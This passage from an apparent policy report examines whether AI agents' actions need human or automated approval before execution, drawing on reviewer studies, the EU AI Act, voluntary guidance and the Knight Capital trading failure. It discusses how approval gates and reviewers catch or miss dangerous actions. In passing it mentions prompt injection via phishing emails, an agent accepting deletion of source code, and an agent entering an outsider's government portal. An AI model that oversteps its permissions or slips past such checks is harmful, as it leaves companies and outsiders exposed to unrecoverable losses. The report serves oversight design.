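$P_o$ is how often two reviewers agree on an action, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree if each assigned labels at random in the usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, a kappa of 0.52, which researchers usually call moderate, corresponds to actual agreement of about 69% if chance agreement is 35%.

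The three reviewers were language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded person, so the figure is at best a rough guide to human disagreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. In Yan's study, agreement among three human annotators was 0.89 when they labelled whether tools handle sensitive data and whether they affect anything outside the user's environment. People may agree well on what an action does and still disagree on whether the risk is acceptable. If so, a company can reduce the disagreement by writing down what its managers should refuse, such as any new account that nobody has confirmed by phone.

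Disagreement of this kind can't explain much of Anthropic's result, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous.

### Fewer decisions, better evidence, other reviewers

Reviewers can make fewer decisions if each one covers more. YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user reviews them together at the end. It prompts the user beforehand only for accesses that it can't undo or that the user has restricted, such as reading a password file. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and it completed about as many tasks either way.

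In 11 further tasks, an ordinary command secretly damaged files. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In one of the other three, a deployment script deleted the source code, and the agent accepted this as normal. The deletion remained in the list for the user's final review, but a program answered the prompts, so these tests don't show whether a tired developer would notice it.

A review at the end can also come too late to prevent wasted work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculated when an agent should pause to minimize the user's total time. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ steps since the last check are correct with probability $p^k$. At 93% per step, an agent completes 16 steps without an error only about 31% of the time. Checking more often takes time but leaves fewer steps to search and redo after an error.

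In a study by Zhou and colleagues, 48 people supervised simulated shopping, image editing and a cooking game, with checks either at calculated points along the way or only at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 participants preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early but added 4.5% when it came late. These results are about time in tasks where the agent can redo a wrong step. They don't cover safety or actions that can't be undone, such as a company's payment to a fraudster. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

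Showing effects instead of commands has more direct support. It helped the volunteers, as well as the approving model that Wu and colleagues tested in CAPER. But a person, unlike a model, might get tired and stop reading the reports after seeing dozens of them.

Someone other than the requester could also approve the action. The employee who asked for the payment wants to finish the month's invoices, while the manager has less reason to hurry but would know less about the task. None of these studies tested this arrangement. If two people each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous actions, together they would catch about 25%. They would catch fewer if they missed the same ones or if each relied on the other to read carefully.

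The most drastic remedy is to take people out of routine cases. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. People can then give more attention to any decisions that still reach them. Hossain and colleagues recommend letting the gate decide what it can and sending people the cases where it lacks evidence. In their tests without people, the gate cut harmful outcomes in 120 malicious runs from 52 to 6 with one agent and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs with the gate in place.

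### Which actions still need a person

Even a poor reviewer can be worth having when a mistake is expensive. Let $p$ be the share of held actions that are harmful, $d$ the share of those that the reviewer catches, $h$ the harm from one, and $c$ the cost of a review. Apart from the delay, a hold pays for itself if

$$p\,d\,h > c$$

Suppose a review takes five minutes and costs $5, and the manager catches 13.6% of fraudulent payments. Holding payments of $12,400 is then worthwhile if more than about one in 340 is fraudulent. For payments of $640, the threshold rises to one in 17. For commands that could destroy a database worth $1 million, it falls to one in 27,000. The formula leaves out fatigue, which lowers the catch rate $d$ as the number of holds increases, so a company that also held the $640 payments would weaken its check on the large ones.

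The 13.6% figure is probably too pessimistic for high-stakes actions. They are rarer, the reviewer has something to lose, and the company can justify a screen that takes half a minute to read. The reviewer can also look for evidence the agent never had. For example, a manager can phone a supplier on the number in last year's contract and ask whether its bank details have changed.

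## Do laws and standards require a check before execution, or only a record?

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether an agent's action needs a check before it runs. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs and to let people intervene, but with one exception it doesn't require anyone to check individual actions in advance. Singapore's government and several national cyber agencies recommend, but don't require, approval before risky actions. US securities law is stricter and has required stockbrokers since 2011 to block certain orders before they reach the market.

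### Logging and stopping in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's duties on logging and oversight apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system once it is in use. Because the article requires only recording, an agent could pay a fraudster and still meet the requirement by logging the payment accurately. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must identify the people who verified a match. For other systems, the article doesn't expressly require the log to name whoever approved an action.

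*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to override or reverse the system's output and interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

A stop button doesn't make an action depend on prior approval, because the agent doesn't wait for anyone to decide whether to press it. Being able to reverse an output helps when the output is a recommendation, but not when it is a leak or a payment that the bank can't recover.

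A provider could still use an approval gate to comply with Article 14, which requires oversight measures to match the system's risks and autonomy. A regulator might even conclude that no weaker measure is effective for an agent that makes irreversible payments, but the article contains no such requirement. Recital 73, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, comes closer by calling, where appropriate, for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". An enforcement point fits this description, but recitals explain a law's purpose and don't create duties.

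The exception is Article 14(5), which again concerns remote biometric identification. The system's safeguards must ensure that "no action or decision is taken by the deployer" on the basis of a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement passes all three tests for control. But it doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

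None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to finish its work, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the Act, so the standards could make approval gates normal practice even though the Act doesn't mention such gates.

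Many agents will fall outside these articles. Annex III covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk. One that pays suppliers probably would not, so the company using it might have no duty under the Act even to log the payments.

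A company that checks agents' actions before they run gets much of its record-keeping from the same system. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* points out that a policy engine can write a time-stamped entry for every call it allows or denies, which supports compliance with Article 12. The company still has to provide the qualified people that Article 14 requires.

### Approval in voluntary guidance

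Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives more specific advice about single actions. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organizations define "significant checkpoints in the agentic workflow that require human approval", such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. The framework describes four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who may only audit actions afterwards. At the third level, the agent works alone but needs approval at critical steps, such as a payment above a predefined amount, as in the company's $10,000 rule.

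IMDA considers it impractical to oversee every workflow continuously at scale. It also warns that reviewers may trust an agent too readily, and suggests monitoring how often they override it and how quickly they respond. This monitoring would show, for example, if a manager approved every payment within two seconds.

In May, six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; CISA, 2026). It warns that attackers could plant instructions in phishing emails to make an email-monitoring agent download malware. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the guidance calls for a person to approve actions "where the cost of error is high", such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. In August, after an incident involving an AI agent, the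 Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to keep a person in the loop who can "review, approve and monitor" what agents do.

Some official wording leaves the choice open. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, written for Australian government agencies, accepts either a human in the loop, who approves actions before they run, or a human on the loop, who watches and can step in. The addendum also calls for "human intervention processes" for irreversible or high-risk actions, which an agency might try to satisfy with a stop button.

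The US standards institute, NIST, is still developing its guidance on agents. It has asked for information on agent security, started a standards initiative and planned additions to its catalogue of security controls. It is also working on agent identity. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) review this work in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities for AI safety. NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary, calls for an explicit go/no-go decision before an organization deploys a system. That decision covers the system as a whole, so a company could approve the accounts agent once and never check its individual payments.

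### What companies told NIST

The companies that answered NIST's request generally didn't want people to have to approve every action. According to Bengio and colleagues, Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, and cited the approval feature in its Copilot Studio as an example. Anthropic and Perplexity warned of approval fatigue.

All three companies sell agents, and frequent interruptions would make their products less attractive. But their concern is reasonable, given how few dangerous commands the testers in Anthropic's later study caught. How well tiered approval works, however, depends on who sets the tiers, and a $10,000 threshold would still miss the $9,400 payment.

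OpenAI argued in its response that incidents can result "from the specific order and combination of tool calls" rather than from one failed check. A law that required a separate check on each call could therefore miss an agent that reads a salary file and then emails a supplier.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, makes the most direct recommendation to check tool calls. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, its list of the main risks for agents recommends validating every sensitive call against a rule written as code. The recommendation is also voluntary, but unlike most of the official guidance, it doesn't rely on a person's attention.

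### Orders that brokers must block

In US stock markets, prior control is a legal duty. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, both for their own trading and for their customers'. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what the rule requires. A broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to prevent the entry of:

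- orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, added up for each customer and for the broker itself;
- orders that exceed price or size limits, either singly or over a short period;
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

These controls resemble a daily spending limit, the $10,000 rule and the identifier that stops a second payment of the same invoice. The broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. The duty applies whether a person or a program wrote the order, so an AI agent that trades through a broker should face the same checks.

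| Text | Status | Check on single actions beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | None; requires logs |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from the same dates | Only for remote biometric identification |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions |
| Cyber agencies' joint guidance | Voluntary | Human approval where errors are costly |
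| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | None; approval of the system before deployment |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Binding since 2011 | Automatic blocking of orders over set limits |

EU payment law also imposes prior control through dynamic linking, which ties the payer's consent to one amount and one payee.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its SMARS program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

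Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again, so when the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. SMARS produced 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion it hadn't meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million.

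Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 automated emails about the fault before the market opened at 9.30 a.m. The emails started at about 8.01 and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

At the open, senior staff noticed large positions building up in one of Knight's accounts. Their main monitoring tool displayed trades only after they had happened and could not block an order. It didn't show the accounts' limits or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. On average, the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second:

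$$\frac{\$3.5\text{ billion} + \$3.15\text{ billion}}{45 \times 60\text{ s}} \approx \$2.5\text{ million per second}$$

At that pace, an automatic block at the limit would have taken effect within about a second. The account also held positions from other sources, so the block might sometimes have stopped legitimate trading.

Knight had checks on orders before they reached SMARS, but none that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. It also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. While SMARS kept trading, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and increased the losses.

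According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers to consider whether their controls were adequate, including those that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

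### Should the law require such checks for agents?

Supporters of a mandate can cite Knight to show why a record and a stop button aren't enough when software acts quickly. Knight's staff had warnings and were watching the positions, but they still needed 45 minutes to stop the orders. A company whose agent can send money or disclose files faces the same difficulty and may not be able to undo the result.

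The harm can also fall on outsiders. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got worse prices. The Medicare portal that OpenAI's agent entered also belonged to an outsider, the Australian government. Companies have less reason to pay for checks that mainly protect other people than for checks that protect their own money.

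A mandate could also make responsibility clearer. The market access rule makes the broker responsible for the orders it sends and requires its chief executive to certify the controls. If a similar law covered agents, a supplier harmed by an agent's action could ask whether the company had a working check on it. They might still argue over whether the check was "reasonably designed".

The main objection to requiring a check before execution is the delay and work it would add. Software can check a call in milliseconds, but people take minutes, and a company would also have to write and maintain rules and deal with false blocks. Small companies would probably find this harder than large ones. A law that required a person to approve every consequential action would also make approval fatigue worse. A law that required a check but let it be automatic would avoid most of the delay and some of the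 fatigue.

Knight's case also supports a second objection, that companies may comply only on paper. The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year. Its compliance staff had concluded that its controls satisfied the rule, largely by listing them and confirming that they worked as intended. They hadn't considered what would happen if SMARS itself failed. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data, and it had fixed that problem without reviewing its other controls. Its chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. Neither he nor the eight senior employees who had signed a report to him realized that anything was wrong.

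A company with agents could similarly hold only payments above $10 million, and it would then have a check before execution that stopped almost nothing. Instead of a list of controls, a regulator could ask for test results, such as how many planted fraudulent payments the check blocked. Still, the Knight case can't show whether the market access rule works overall, because an order that a broker blocks doesn't lead to an enforcement case.

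The rule may also be hard to copy for agents. A broker can check a stock order's price and quantity against numerical limits, but a shell command has no price or quantity. Every order also reaches the exchange through a broker, so the broker is the obvious party to make responsible for the check. Bengio and colleagues note that with agents, the developer, the company using the agent, the cloud platform and the open-source community each control a different part of the system. If a coding agent deletes a customer's database on a rented server, it isn't obvious which of them should have checked the command before it ran.

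A narrow legal requirement to check actions before they run looks more workable than a general one. It could cover payments and the deletion of critical records, which the voluntary guidance already mentions and which a gate can usually recognize. The law could require a decision before each of these actions runs, a check that fails closed, and regular testing of that check. The company could choose whether a rule, a model or a person makes the decision.
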